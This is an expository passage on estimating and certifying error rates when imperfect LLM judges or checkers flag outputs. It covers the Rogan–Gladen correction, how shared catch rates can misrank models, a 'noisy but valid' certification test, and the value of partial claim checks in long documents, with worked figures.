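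Rogan–Gladen has stricter requirements. For a checker with c = 1 − f to improve on labels alone, Lee and colleagues' formula requires c to be above about 85% when half the outputs are wrong, and above about 95% when 6.6% are. Lee and colleagues report that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena, the website where users vote between two models' answers, reached the required accuracy, though stronger judges came closer.

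### One set of rates for several producers

Catch rates tend to fall as producers improve, so if a team measures c and f once and reuses them for every producer, the Rogan–Gladen correction will underestimate the error rates of better producers. This limits the method's usefulness, because such reuse is how it would save the most labels.

Suppose a team switches to a stronger producer and the flag rate falls from 8% to 5%. Correcting with the old rates gives an error rate of 2.3%, with 0.7% of passed outputs wrong. If the catch rate has actually fallen from 72% to 40%, the true error rate is 4.3%. The new producer still makes fewer errors overall than the old one, but 2.7% of passed outputs are now wrong, up from 2% before the switch.

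Correcting with shared rates can even rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With shared rates, the correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind using one judge and 21.8 using another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected judgements also favoured Qwen, but by only 12.7 and 11.5 points, so the correction made the error worse.

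The judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers, with a J of 0.38 and 0.53, than Gemma's, with 0.09 and 0.18. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals then stretched from about −64 to as much as +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels favoured the right model but overstated its lead, putting it at 14 to 15 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. In biology, this would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind. An interval that includes zero is only weak support for sharing the rates, especially when the models are close. A team also needs labels from every model to calculate these differences, which uses up some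 of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

### Showing that the error rate is below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to show that the error rate is below some limit α, for example before releasing a product. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a test that does this with an imperfect judge. If the error rate were exactly α, the judge would flag a share f + (c − f)α of the outputs. The test certifies the batch only if the observed flag rate is below this share by a margin that allows for uncertainty in c, f and the flag rate.

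Suppose we use the earlier audit of 50 wrong and 500 right outputs, and accept a 5% risk of certifying a batch that is at the limit. If the limit is a 10% error rate, the checker would flag 10.3% of outputs in a batch at the limit. Subtracting a safety margin of 1.7 points gives a cutoff of 8.6%, so a batch of 10,000 outputs with a flag rate of 8% passes. If the limit is 9%, the cutoff is just below 8%, and the same batch narrowly fails.

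If the team knew c and f exactly, it could certify the 10% limit with any flag rate up to 9.8%. Feng and colleagues call the difference in performance between knowing these values and estimating them the "oracle gap". A team can narrow it by labelling more outputs for the audit.

They also derive a condition under which their test is more likely to certify a good batch than a direct test on the same number of random human labels. The checker in this example doesn't meet it. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, their test beat the direct one when the judge was good, but tests based on PPI usually did even better. The argument for their test is that it shows how c and f affect the decision, which can help a team choose a judge.

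The test is least reliable when failures are rare, because it relies on normal approximations. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 5,000 labeled outputs will include only about five errors, far too few to measure c. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and run the test, since this makes false certification more likely.

### Long documents and partial checks

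A long document is a batch of claims, but readers often rely on all of them. If all 40 claims in a document passed and 2% of passed claims are wrong, the document contains 0.8 errors on average. If errors are independent, it has a 45% chance of containing none. In practice, errors probably cluster in some documents, so more than 45% of such documents would be free of errors, and the rest would have more errors each on average.

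Often nobody checks every claim. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a pass is worth when a reviewer checks only a random sample. If k of n claims are false and the reviewer checks b of them, the probability that the sample contains no false claim is

C(n − k, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. For a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and five checked, this is (35 × 34) / (40 × 39), or 76%. So the document passes about three-quarters of the time even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

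Bańka and Chudziak assume a perfect reviewer, but the calculation is easy to extend to an imperfect one. The sample contains exactly one of the two false claims 22.4% of the time and both 1.3% of the time. A checker with a 70% catch rate misses a single false claim 30% of the time, and misses both 9% of the time if its misses are independent. With this checker, the document passes 83% of the time.

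The table below shows how likely a 40-claim document is to have no false claims if it passes the check. It assumes that half of all documents have no false claims, the other half have two each, and the checker raises no false alarms.

| Claims checked | Perfect checker | Checker that catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 55% |
| 10 | 64% | 60% |
| 20 | 80% | 70% |
| 40 | 100% | 92% |

When the team checks only five claims, a better checker hardly helps, because most of the false claims are not in the sample. Checking all 40 claims with the weaker checker helps far more than checking five with a perfect one. To be 90% sure of a document that passes, the team needs to check 27 claims with the perfect checker or 39 with the weaker one. The weaker checker can't reach 95% in a single round, even if it checks all 40.

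False alarms add up too. If the checker wrongly flags 3.4% of correct claims, a 40-claim document with no errors has only a 25% chance of passing without a flag. A team that checks every claim should therefore review the flagged claims instead of rejecting the whole document.

Adding true claims to a document makes a partial check less informative. If a faulty document has two false claims and a reviewer checks five claims without error, the document passes 22% of the time when it has 10 claims and 88% of the time when it has 80. Still assuming that half of documents are right, the probability that a passed document is right falls from 82% to 53%. To keep that probability at or above 80%, the reviewer has to check five of 10 claims but 40 of 80. The drop is much smaller if the number of errors grows with the document's length. For example, if a fifth of the claims in faulty documents are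 false, the probability falls only from 82% to 76%.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on documents assembled from labelled claims in two fact-checking datasets. They sampled claims at random and used the labels as a perfect checker, so the experiments met the formula's assumptions and close agreement was expected. In real documents, errors may be related, and some claims matter much more than others.

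Partial checks are much more useful for estimating the error rate across many documents. Suppose a team checks five claims in each of 200 documents, and 5% of all claims are false. With a catch rate of 70% and no false alarms, the checker flags about 35 of the 1,000 claims. Dividing the 3.5% flag rate by 0.7 recovers the 5%. The 95% interval is about 3.4% to 6.6% if the catch rate is known exactly and errors don't cluster by document.
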